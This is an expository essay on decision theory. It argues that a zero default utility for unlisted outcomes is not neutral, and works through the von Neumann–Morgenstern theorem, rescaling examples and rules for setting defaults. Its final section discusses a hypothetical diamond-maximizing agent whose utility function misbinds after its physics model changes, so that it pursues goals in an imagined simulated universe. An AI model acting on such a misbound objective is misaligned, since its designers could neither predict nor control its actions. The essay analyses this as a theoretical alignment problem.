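# Why a utility of zero is not a neutral value for an expected-utility agent

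## What utility numbers say and what they leave open

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average utility. The agent is usually a person but can also be a company or a computer program. The numbers only compare outcomes with one another. A utility of 7 means nothing until one knows which outcomes have utilities of 5 or 12. The same is true of 0, so a utility of 0 does not mark an outcome as neutral or worthless.

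When someone specifies utilities for only some outcomes, the others can still happen, so the agent still has to weigh them. Any number assigned to these outcomes, including zero, ranks them against the rest, so zero is not a harmless default. To see where zero ranks them, one has to know where utility numbers come from and how much freedom there is in choosing them.

### From rankings to gambles

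A preference is a comparison. To prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam is to find a holiday in Bangkok more desirable, or more worth choosing, than one in Amsterdam. To be indifferent is to find each at least as desirable as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order can represent that ranking, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 1,000. Numbers used this way are called ordinal utilities. They represent only the order, so averaging them is meaningless. For example, a coin toss between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while a coin toss between outcomes with 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of the outcomes but raises the second average to 5, so the second coin toss now has the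 higher average.

To compare risky options, one needs to know how far apart the outcomes lie. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these distances with *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0, and at some p in between she finds the two equally good. If this happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam has 0 and Cardiff has 1. If it happened at p = 1/20, Bangkok would be barely better than Amsterdam, since a slim chance of Cardiff would be enough to match it.

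The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum, over all its outcomes, of the outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The traveller's lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, which equals the utility of Bangkok because she finds the two equally good.

Once the worst and best outcomes have utilities, each outcome between them requires one more fact about which gambles the agent finds equally good. *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) ranks four outcomes from worst to best: Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven. Coal is as good as a 3/4 chance of Death with a 1/4 chance of Heaven, and Cake is as good as a 2/3 chance of Coal with a 1/3 chance of Heaven. If Death has utility 0 and Heaven has utility 1, then Coal has utility 1/4 and Cake has utility 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2.

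### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Measuring utility with gambles assumes that the agent judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern offered a theorem to justify this assumption, starting from preferences alone. The modern version uses a finite set of outcomes and all lotteries over them, including those whose prizes are other lotteries. The agent's preferences among these must satisfy four axioms.

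1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other. No pair is beyond comparison.
2. *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, this stays so when both become part of a larger gamble, each with the same probability and with the same third prize C otherwise.

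The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's.

The list of axioms is tidier than von Neumann and Morgenstern's original, which never mentioned Independence explicitly. They applied probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single ones. This assumes Independence implicitly, so their mathematics was correct. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, traced the first published statements of the condition to papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in 1950. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility*, nevertheless hold that von Neumann and Morgenstern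 should have stated it.

Philosophers seriously dispute three of the axioms. Critics of Completeness doubt that everyone can compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty. Critics of Continuity note that many people say they would not accept any probability of death, however small, for $10. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choice that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so Independence forbids this combination of preferences,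 and no utility function over the dollar amounts fits it. These disputes are about whether real or rational agents must have utility functions. If an agent does have one, the theorem settles how much its numbers mean.

### How far the numbers are free

Under the uniqueness clause of the expected-utility theorem, two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries if and only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other. A *positive affine transformation* replaces every utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero and b is any number. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expected Utility* states the clause for an agent with at least one strict preference, because if an agent is indifferent between all lotteries, there is no difference in utility to use as a unit.

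One direction takes two lines. Let L and M be any two lotteries, and let EU′ be the expected utility after the transformation.

EU′(L) = Σ pᵢ·(a·uᵢ + b) = a·Σ pᵢ·uᵢ + b·Σ pᵢ = a·EU(L) + b

EU′(L) − EU′(M) = a·(EU(L) − EU(M))

Since a is positive, the difference keeps its sign, so the same lottery is still better. The constant b drops out because it is added to every outcome's utility and the probabilities sum to one.

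For the other direction, suppose that u and v both represent the agent's preferences. Call the worst outcome W and the best one B. By Continuity, any outcome x is as good as some lottery that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. The agent's preferences determine p, so it is the same for both functions. Hence u(x) lies the fraction p of the way from u(W) to u(B), and v(x) lies the same fraction of the way from v(W) to v(B). Eliminating p gives v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a = (v(B) − v(W)) / (u(B) − u(W)) and b = v(W) − a·u(W). No other transformation of u represents the same preferences. Squaring the traveller's utilities, for instance, keeps Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 but moves Bangkok from 3/4 to 9/16. The cities stay in the same order, but the squared utilities would imply that she strictly prefers the lottery that she in fact finds exactly as good as Bangkok.

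In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote out the proof of both halves of the theorem, existence and uniqueness, in Lean 4, software that verified each step.

### What a change of scale preserves

The traveller's preferences look like this on three scales, each as correct as the others:

| Scale | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4u − 4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

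The order of the cities and the ratio of utility differences are the same in every row. The difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff, whether the differences are 3/4 and 1/4 or 3 and 1. The ratio stays the same in general because subtracting one utility from another cancels b, and dividing one difference by another cancels a.

The other features of the numbers depend on the choice of scale. Bangkok's utility is positive on two scales and negative on the third, so the sign of a utility has no meaning on its own. Cardiff's utility is five times Amsterdam's in the second row but not in the others, so the ratio of two utilities doesn't measure how many times better one city is than another. Amsterdam has a utility of zero in the first row, Cardiff has it in the third, and no city has it in the second.

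Temperature works the same way, and Goodsell uses it to explain the point. Water freezes at 0 °C, which is the same temperature as 32 °F. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 °F and 50 °F. But the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 15 °C on either scale.

Outcomes can be good or bad, but preferences over lotteries don't reveal which are which, so they give no basis for reserving negative utilities for the bad ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people both rank the cities as the traveller does, and both are indifferent at 3/4. One regards Cardiff as a dream come true, and the other regards it as only the least bad option. They make identical choices among these lotteries, and the same utility functions describe both. An absolute utility, which would measure whether an outcome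 is good or bad in itself, requires assumptions beyond those of the theorem.

*Pinpointing Utility*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the extreme example of a person in hell who must choose among three horrors. The best of them gets utility 1, the worst gets 0, and the one in between gets 0.999. No negative number appears, and the essay claims that none should, because the decision has the same form as choosing lunch. This is counterintuitive, but it is right about the mathematics of one isolated choice.

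The theorem leaves the zero point and the unit open, so somebody has to choose them, and that choice is called the *normalisation* of the utility function. A common one sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Another sets a familiar outcome, such as an ordinary day, at 0 and takes as its unit the improvement that a good sandwich would make to it. Arbital's *Utility function*, an introductory article, gives chocolate ice cream 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. That zero is also a choice, although having no ice cream seems like a natural zero. The article notes that adding 5 to all three numbers doesn't change behaviour. No ice cream then has a utility of 5, although the outcome is the same, and the agent still prefers certain vanilla to a coin toss between chocolate and no ice cream, with expected utilities of 10 and 9 instead of 5 and 4.

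### Outcomes without a number

All of this assumes that every outcome has a utility. *Pinpointing Utility* lists this among the conditions that define the concept, and the theorem secures it through Completeness, which requires the agent to compare every pair of lotteries and so gives every outcome a place on the utility scale. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which covers choices where the probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, also requires every outcome to have a utility. An option in Savage's theory assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and its expected utility is a sum with one term for each state, so the sum can't be calculated if an outcome has no utility. Savage's utilities are also unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so the agent's beliefs do not determine a zero point.

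People who write down a utility function rarely cover every possible outcome. They usually produce a *partial utility function*, which assigns numbers to only some outcomes. Those outcomes are *in-domain*, and all others are *out-of-domain*.

Some preferences determine others, but the utilities of known outcomes don't determine the utility of a new one. Suppose someone is indifferent between a good sandwich and a 1/500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale, and also between the sandwich and a 30 per cent chance of sun on a day when rain was otherwise certain. Then a certain sunny day must be worth a 1/150 chance of being a whale, because 30 per cent of 1/150 is 1/500. This inference links outcomes that already appear in the gambles. Suppose we add Dublin to the traveller's three cities, on the scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If she finds Amsterdam exactly as good as a lottery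 with a 9/10 chance of Cardiff and a 1/10 chance of Dublin, Dublin has utility −9. If she finds Cardiff exactly as good as an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam, Dublin has utility 2. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are compatible with both values and every value in between, so we need a further fact about her preferences to determine Dublin's utility.

An agent with a partial utility function may have to act when some possible outcomes have no assigned utility. If Dublin is one of those outcomes and an option could end there, the agent needs a number for Dublin to calculate the option's expected utility. The *default value* is the number the agent uses, explicitly or implicitly, for out-of-domain outcomes. A programmer can set it explicitly by writing that any outcome not on the list has utility 0. An implicit default is easier to overlook. A program that sums probability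 times utility over the listed outcomes and skips the rest also gives the rest a utility of 0, because leaving out a term is the same as adding zero.

Zero is not a neutral default for an outcome that nobody has evaluated, such as Dublin, even though it adds nothing to the sum. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, a short forum post, gives an example in which a preference between ice creams reverses under a change of scale because the outcome "neither" stays at 0.

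## An outcome left out of the rescaling: how a fixed zero becomes a ranking

In *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, an agent assigns vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate a utility of 8. It can have vanilla for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of chocolate. Half of 8 is 4, which is more than 3, so the agent takes the chance. Adding 4 to both utilities gives vanilla 7 and chocolate 12. Half of 12 is 6, which is less than 7, so the agent now prefers vanilla, even though adding a constant is a positive affine transformation and should leave preferences unchanged.

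Readers of the post quickly found the mistake. A 50 per cent chance of chocolate is also a 50 per cent chance of getting neither flavour, and the utility of "neither" was implicitly counted as 0 both before and after the change. If "neither" also goes up by 4, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. That is more than the 7 for certain vanilla, so the agent still prefers the gamble, as it did before the change. One reader interpreted the gamble differently, as an even chance of chocolate or vanilla. On that reading the preference stays the same because every possible outcome goes up by 4. The gamble beats certain vanilla by 5.5 to 3 before the change and by 9.5 to 7 after it.

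Adding 4 to only two of the three utilities produces an agent with different tastes. Another reader suggested looking at a ratio of differences, since no change of scale can affect it. The step from "neither" to chocolate is originally 8/3 (about 2.67) times the step from "neither" to vanilla, but only 12/7 (about 1.71) times after the partial change. An even chance of chocolate beats certain vanilla only if this ratio is above 2. The original agent gives up certain vanilla for any chance of chocolate above 37.5 per cent, while the altered agent needs a chance above about 58 per cent. Goodsell distinguishes between putting new numbers on the same outcomes and replacing the outcomes. Adding 4 to all three utilities only changes the numbers, but adding it to just the two flavours has the same effect on choices as replacing "neither" with something 4 units worse.

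### A fee for leaving the list

The same thing happens with any partial utility function. Let q be an option's *exit probability*, the probability that it leads to an out-of-domain outcome. Let m be the option's expected utility if it does not, and let v be the default value. Then the option's expected utility is

EU = (1 − q)·m + q·v

For certain vanilla, q is 0 and m is 3. For the chance of chocolate, q is 1/2 and m is 8. Now add b to every in-domain utility and leave the default at zero:

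(1 − q)·(m + b) + q·0 = (1 − q)·m + b − q·b

The term b is the same for every option, so it can't affect a choice. The term −q·b varies with an option's exit probability. If b is positive, this term subtracts b from the expected utility of an option that is certain to leave the list, and a tenth of b from that of an option with a 10 per cent chance of leaving it. If b is negative, the term adds to expected utility instead. In the ice-cream puzzle, b is 4 and the gamble has an exit probability of 1/2, so the gamble loses 2. It led vanilla by only 1, so it now ranks below vanilla. If b had been 1, the gamble would have lost 1/2 and stayed ahead, and if b had been 2, the two options would have tied.

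Arbital's example has three options with different probabilities of no ice cream. With vanilla at 5, chocolate at 8 and no ice cream at 0, a 70 per cent chance of chocolate ranks first with an expected utility of 5.6, certain vanilla second with 5, and a 50 per cent chance of chocolate last with 4. Suppose someone adds 5 to the two flavours but leaves "no ice cream" at 0. Compared with adding 5 to all three outcomes, this lowers the expected utility of the 70 per cent chance by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and that of the 50 per cent chance by 2.5, but doesn't affect certain vanilla. Vanilla now ranks first with 10, ahead of the 70 per cent chance with 9.1 and the 50 per cent chance with 6.5.

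The fee can determine the agent's preference between any two options with different exit probabilities. If b is large enough, the fee outweighs everything else and the agent prefers the option with the lower exit probability, while a negative enough b makes it prefer the other. So whoever chooses the zero point of the in-domain utilities can produce either preference without changing the agent's preferences among in-domain outcomes.

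### Where a fixed number lands

A default value of c on the scale au + b is equivalent to a default value of (c − b)/a on the original scale u. For c = 0 this is −b/a, which can be any number. For example, the traveller discussed earlier has a utility function that covers Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff but not Dublin, and Dublin gets a default of zero. She can choose Bangkok for certain or a trip with a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 30 per cent chance of Dublin.

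| Scale | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Where a zero default puts Dublin | Expected utility of the risky trip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 3/4 | 1 | level with Amsterdam | 0.7 | Bangkok |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | below all three | 3.5 | Bangkok |
| 4u − 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | between Amsterdam and Bangkok | 1.4 | risky trip |
| 4u − 5 | −5 | −2 | −1 | above all three | −0.7 | risky trip |

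If all the in-domain utilities are positive, a default of zero ranks the unknown outcome below everything on the list, and the agent will give up a good deal to avoid it. If they are all negative, the unknown outcome ranks above everything on the list, and the agent seeks it out. If some are positive and some negative, the agent prefers the unknown outcome to the negative ones and avoids it in favour of the positive ones. The ranking changes in this way even though Dublin itself is the same in every row of the table.

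On the sandwich scale in *Pinpointing Utility*, a normal day is at 0 and a day as a whale is at 500, so an unlisted outcome that defaults to zero is as good as a normal day. If we move the zero point to the day as a whale, a normal day is at −500, and the same default makes the unlisted outcome 500 sandwiches better than a normal day. The essay recommends rescaling each problem to run from 0 to 1 because this removes redundant information such as minus signs. But if unlisted outcomes default to zero, minus signs are not redundant, because they show which outcomes rank below the unlisted ones.

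Zero has one advantage over other defaults, which is that multiplying the in-domain utilities by a, and adding nothing, doesn't change which option is best. An option with a zero default goes from (1 − q)·m to a·(1 − q)·m, so all options change in proportion. With any other default, even this rescaling can change the agent's choice. Suppose a programmer gives every unlisted outcome a penalty of −1. With vanilla at 3 and chocolate at 8, the chance of chocolate has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, and the agent prefers it to vanilla. Dividing the flavours' utilities by ten gives vanilla 0.3 and the gamble 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent now prefers vanilla, because the unchanged penalty is ten times as large relative to the flavours' utilities.

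A zero default may look safer than it is partly because people who work with utilities know that the unit is arbitrary, and changing the unit causes no trouble for a zero default. *Terminology suggestion*, a forum post, argues that "utils", the usual word for units of utility, encourages this way of thinking. The word is a reminder that the unit is a choice, but it makes utility sound like a quantity of stuff, of which there could be none. The post proposes "degrees utility" instead, since nobody thinks that 0 °C means no temperature.

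### When the default cancels

Sometimes a zero default does no harm. Suppose that every available option has the same exit probability q. The difference between two of them, with in-domain averages m₁ and m₂, is

(1 − q)·m₁ + q·v − (1 − q)·m₂ − q·v = (1 − q)·(m₁ − m₂)

The default cancels out of the comparison, and so does any b we add to the in-domain utilities. Suppose a shop is closed half the time, and the agent must decide in advance whether to order vanilla or chocolate. Chocolate has an expected utility of 4 and vanilla 1.5. If we add 4 to the utilities of the two flavours and nothing to "neither", the expected utilities become 6 and 3.5, so chocolate still leads by 2.5. An exit probability of zero for every option is a special case of equal exit probabilities.

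This follows from the Independence axiom. A closed shop is a third prospect with the same probability under both orders, so the agent can compare the orders without knowing how bad a closed shop is.

However, independence requires the third prospect to be the same for both options, and equal exit probabilities don't guarantee that. Suppose two flights each have a 10 per cent chance of a diversion, one to Dublin and the other to Reykjavik, and the traveller's utility function covers neither city. If both cities get the same default utility, it cancels out when she compares the flights, whether it is 0, 5 or −5. But if she would love Dublin and hate Reykjavik, it is a mistake to give them the same utility.

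### Zero as the value of a closed business

Economists have a similar problem with firms that leave a market. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, study models in which a firm, such as a hotel chain, decides in each period whether to operate in a town. It pays an entry cost when it opens and a fixed cost while it operates. When it closes, it receives a scrap value, such as the proceeds from selling its land and building. Researchers try to infer these three amounts from when firms open and close, but they can identify only two combinations of them. One is the entry cost minus the scrap value. The other is the fixed cost plus the entry cost, minus the discounted scrap value expected in the next period. Many researchers therefore set the scrap value to zero and call this a normalisation.

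Money has a real zero, unlike utility, so a scrap value of zero is a definite claim that closing brings in nothing. If that claim is false, the other estimates adjust to offset the error. The estimated entry cost equals the true entry cost minus the true scrap value. The estimated fixed cost equals the true fixed cost plus the true current scrap value, minus the discounted true scrap value expected next period. With these adjustments, the model fits the firms' decisions exactly as well as it would with the true amounts. It also correctly predicts the effect of an entry subsidy of known size, or of any other change that adds a known amount to costs or profits.

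Setting the scrap value to zero gives wrong answers to other questions. The estimated fixed cost now includes firms' expectations about future scrap values, which they formed while land prices behaved in a certain way. If a researcher asks what firms would do if land prices behaved differently, the estimate still contains the old expectations. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulated retailers who must own land and cut the average land price by ten per cent. In the true model, firms become less likely to enter or to stay at any given current price. They expect cheaper land later, so newcomers wait and existing firms sell before their land loses value. The model with a scrap value of zero instead predicts that firms become more likely to enter and to stay.

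So a zero can be harmless for all the choices used to estimate a model and still reverse the model's predictions when circumstances change. The same is true of a default utility. If an agent has chosen only among options with equal exit probabilities, we can't tell from its choices whether the default is any good.

### No number is neutral in every choice

If zero isn't neutral, one might look for another number that is. A default utility would be neutral only if moving some probability from a listed outcome to an unlisted one made an option neither better nor worse.

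Suppose that an option gives some probability to a listed outcome x, and move a small part ε of that probability to an out-of-domain outcome. The option loses ε·u(x) and gains ε·v, so its expected utility changes by

ε·(v − u(x))

This is zero only if v = u(x). For v to be neutral in every choice, it must equal u(x) for every listed outcome x, so all the listed outcomes must have the same utility. The agent would then be indifferent among them, a preference that MIT OpenCourseWare calls trivial. Otherwise, at least two listed outcomes have different utilities, so the default lies above or below at least one of them.

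The proof holds on any single scale, so an agent has no neutral default even if nobody rescales her utilities. A default can still be neutral in a particular choice. If Dublin gets 3/4 on the traveller's original scale, replacing a chance of Bangkok with an equal chance of Dublin makes no difference to her. But replacing a chance of Amsterdam with Dublin is an improvement, and replacing a chance of Cardiff with it is a loss. She can avoid ranking Dublin only by giving up Completeness.

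### Rules that move with the scale

Since a default always ranks the unknown, the least one can ask is that the ranking should not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. This is a condition on the rule that sets the default. A rule is *affine-equivariant* if it turns v into av + b whenever the in-domain utilities turn from u into au + b. In that case an option's expected utility becomes

(1 − q)·(a·m + b) + q·(a·v + b) = a·[(1 − q)·m + q·v] + b

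Every option's expected utility has gone through the same positive affine transformation, so the agent's choices stay the same, whatever the exit probabilities are.

Goodsell discusses a similar requirement by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that a theory assigning values to gambles should rank them the same way whichever of the equally correct utility functions one starts from. The uniqueness theorem alone doesn't prove this requirement. The argument for it is that violating it would make the ranking depend on something other than probabilities and the relative distances between outcomes. With a fixed default of zero, the ranking also depends on the position of the zero point, which carries no information about the outcomes.

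We can test a default on the ice-cream utilities, where vanilla and chocolate are the only listed outcomes. If we add 4 to both utilities, an equivariant default must also go up by 4, and if we double both, it must double.

| Rule for the default | Vanilla 3, chocolate 8 | After adding 4 | After doubling | Equivariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| A penalty of −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | no |
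| The worst listed outcome | 3 | 7 | 6 | yes |
| The best listed outcome | 8 | 12 | 16 | yes |
| Halfway between worst and best | 5.5 | 9.5 | 11 | yes |
| Half of the best utility | 4 | 6 | 8 | no |
| The worst utility minus 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | no |
| The worst utility minus 3/5 of the gap between worst and best | 0 | 4 | 0 | yes |

The worst and best outcomes pass in general because a positive affine transformation never changes the order of the utilities. The worst outcome remains the worst, and its utility goes from u to au + b like any other. A designated outcome also passes. If the rule is "as good as vanilla", the default is vanilla's utility, which is rescaled in the same way. A fixed-weight average passes if its weights add up to one, as the probabilities in an expected utility do, because the new average is then a times the old average plus b.

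"Half of the best utility" fails because its only weight is 1/2, so adding b to every utility raises it by only b/2. A constant c also fails, because it would have to satisfy c = a·c + b for every positive a and every b, and no number does.

Passing this test doesn't make a default correct. Someone who likes ice cream will find "neither" worse than vanilla, but the worst-outcome rule gives the two the same utility, and the other simple rules that pass give "neither" a higher one. The last rule in the table gives this person's true utility for "neither" on every scale, 0 at first and 4 after the shift. That rule works only because someone knew how much this person dislikes going without ice cream and expressed it as a share, 3/5, of the gap between the two flavours' utilities. No rule could have derived that share from the utilities of vanilla and chocolate.

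### Averages and their weights

A default halfway between worst and best is one case of a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that he proposed it in 1951 for situations in which the evidence is too thin to give probabilities to the possible states of the world. The agent scores each option by a weighted average of its best-case and worst-case utilities, using the same weights for all options. Applying the formula once to the whole list of in-domain outcomes gives a default value. With a weight of 0.3 on the best outcome and 0.7 on the worst, the ice-cream default is 4.5, and it rises to 8.5 when we add 4 to every flavour's utility.

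The weights have to stay fixed when the scale changes. The essay also mentions rules whose weights depend on the best and worst utilities, for example on their difference or ratio, but these rules generally fail the test. Doubling all utilities doubles the difference, which can change weights that depend on it. Adding a constant changes the ratio but not the difference.

An equal-weight average of all listed outcomes is affine-equivariant and takes in more than the extremes, but it depends on how finely someone has divided up the outcomes. With vanilla at 3 and chocolate at 8, the average is 5.5. If the list has separate entries for chocolate in a cone and chocolate in a cup, each with a utility of 8, the average rises to about 6.3, although only the list has changed. Hurwicz proved that only the best and worst cases can count if four conditions hold. The agent's preferences are transitive,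 an option that is better in every state is better overall, it makes no difference which state yields which utility, and merging two states makes no difference if neither option distinguishes between them. The last condition rules out this sort of dependence on how outcomes are divided. The essay calls the result too restrictive. It means that an option with possible utilities of 0, 5 and 8 is no better than one with 0, 3 and 8, even if the first is never worse in any state and sometimes better.

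*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) reaches a weighted average from a more cautious starting point. Its agent considers a set of probability distributions and doesn't know which is right. The agent ranks one option above another only if the option does better under both the least favourable distribution and the most favourable one, which leaves many pairs of options unranked. If the agent has to choose anyway, then under the paper's conditions it ranks options by a weighted average of the two evaluations, with the same weight for every option. The weight describes how optimistic the agent is. An agent that uses such an average as a default therefore needs to know how optimistic it is, which its utilities for listed outcomes don't determine.

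The weights can also come from what the agent knows about the unlisted outcomes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, did this for an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. In the example, the agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. A program compared how moving left or right works in each model and what the agent would see at each position, and matched each new position to a probability distribution over the old ones. The new ends matched the old ends, and the new middle position matched the second and third old positions with a probability of about one half each. The utility of each new position is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

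The original utilities were 1 for the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, and the new ones come out the same. Had they been 5 and 4, the new ones would have been too, because the weights don't depend on the utilities and add up to one for each new position. Under a rule that gives zero to any position without a clear counterpart, utilities of 1 and 0 make the middle of the corridor as good as any other position short of the goal, but utilities of 5 and 4 make it far worse than all the others, and the agent might refuse to walk through it. De Blanc left open how an agent should extend its utilities within a single model when it has them for only some of the states.

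### Normalising first and then using zero

There is an obvious way to rescue the zero default. Before using it, rescale the in-domain utilities so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1:

n(x) = (u(x) − worst) / (best − worst)

Starting from au + b instead of u gives the same normalised utilities, because the b cancels in the numerator and the a cancels between numerator and denominator. A default of zero on this scale therefore gives the same choices whatever the original scale.

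On the normalised scale, only the worst listed outcome, or several outcomes tied for worst, can have a utility of 0. "Normalise, then use zero" is therefore the worst-outcome rule, which ranks every unlisted outcome level with the worst listed one. If the normalisation instead puts the best outcome at 0, the same procedure ranks unlisted outcomes level with the best. If it puts the average of the listed utilities at 0, unlisted outcomes get the average, and if it puts an ordinary day at 0, they rank level with an ordinary day. Each of these normalisations passes the test, but they imply different choices for the agent.

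Other constants can also be used once the normalisation is part of the rule. On the scale from 0 to 1, a default of c corresponds to worst + c·(best − worst) on the original scale. A penalty of −1 means that the unlisted outcome is as far below the worst listed outcome as the worst is below the best. The ice-cream lover's "neither" has a normalised utility of −0.6, and using that as the default gives the last rule in the table again.

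Normalising also makes the meaning of a zero default depend on which outcomes are listed, because the worst of them always gets 0. With only vanilla and chocolate listed, their normalised utilities are 0 and 1. A default of zero makes the half chance of chocolate worth 0.5, so the agent prefers it to vanilla. If we add liquorice, with a utility of −4 on the original scale, the normalised utilities become 0 for liquorice, 7/12 (about 0.58) for vanilla and 1 for chocolate. The half chance of chocolate is still worth 0.5, so the agent now prefers vanilla, although neither option can lead to liquorice. With a default of "as good as vanilla", the agent would prefer the half chance of chocolate in both cases.

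## A diamond-making agent whose physics turns out to be wrong

Someone who forgets to list Dublin or "neither flavour" can add it later and ask the agent what it is worth. Other outcomes are missing because nobody yet knows they are possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes an imaginary agent that can run into such outcomes. Its goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Nobody knows how to write this agent's program, even though it has unlimited computing power and its goal doesn't require defining anything as contested as human happiness.

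In the simplest version, the agent runs on a computer that the rest of the world cannot affect, and it never meets another agent like itself. According to Arbital, the main remaining difficulty is the *ontology identification problem*. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to describe the world. The problem is how to connect a utility function to the agent's ontology when nobody knows in advance what that ontology will look like.

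### Counting objects that have vanished from the model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their agent's model of the world, every atom is a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects in the model whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic, after AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about what it will observe. AIXI-atomic considers only universes that consist of classical atoms, so its utility function can be computed for every universe it considers.

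Then the agent sees experimental results that point to nuclei and quantum fields. A human chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep counting diamonds as before. Arbital calls this repair *utility rebinding* and treats finding a formula for it as an open problem. AIXI-atomic can't make the repair because it can't consider a universe with nuclei. The simplest hypothesis left to it is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise the diamond in the universe around that computer, and nobody knows what it would do to achieve this.

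A tutorial on the same problem, *ontology identification*, changes one assumption so that the agent can consider universes with other laws of physics. Its utility function returns 0 for these universes because it detects no carbon atoms to count. As evidence comes in, the agent becomes almost certain that it lives in a quantum universe, but it still chooses its actions for the sake of the tiny remaining probability that the universe consists of classical atoms.

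The 0 in this example comes from a count, and a count has a real zero. A universe of classical atoms without any diamond contains 0 tonnes of it. But the program also returns 0 for a universe it can't interpret, even one full of what we would ordinarily call diamonds, so a 0 can mean either that there is no diamond or that the program has no answer.

A utility function that looks for objects of type 6 would fail just as badly if the agent kept the same physics and merely reorganised its model. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

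### Three options on three scales

Suppose the agent has enough carbon for 100 tonnes of diamond and its utility is proportional to the tonnage it makes. Option A yields 70 tonnes for sure. Option B is a hotter process that has a 0.8 probability of yielding 90 tonnes. Otherwise, it breaks the atoms apart, leaving a state the atomic theory can't describe. Option C leads to such a state for sure. Such states have a default utility of 0.

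| Utility of 0 and 100 tonnes | A | B | C | Ranking | An undescribed state is as good as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0 | B, A, C | 0 tonnes |
| 1 and 2 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 0 | A, B, C | −100 tonnes |
| −1 and 0 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0 | C, B, A | 100 tonnes |

All three scales agree about every gamble that involves only tonnes of diamond, but each ranks a different option first, and the third scale's ranking is the exact reverse of the second's. The figure of −100 tonnes means that an undescribed state is as far below having no diamond, in utility, as having no diamond is below having 100 tonnes.

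We can find every possible ranking by setting the value of an undescribed state at t tonnes. B is then worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2t = 72 + 0.2t tonnes, so it beats A if t is above −10. C beats A if t is above 70 and beats B if t is above 90. If t is between 70 and 90, there is a fourth ranking, B, C, A. A utility scale from −0.8 to 0.2 produces this ranking, with utilities of 0.08 for B, 0 for C and −0.10 for A.

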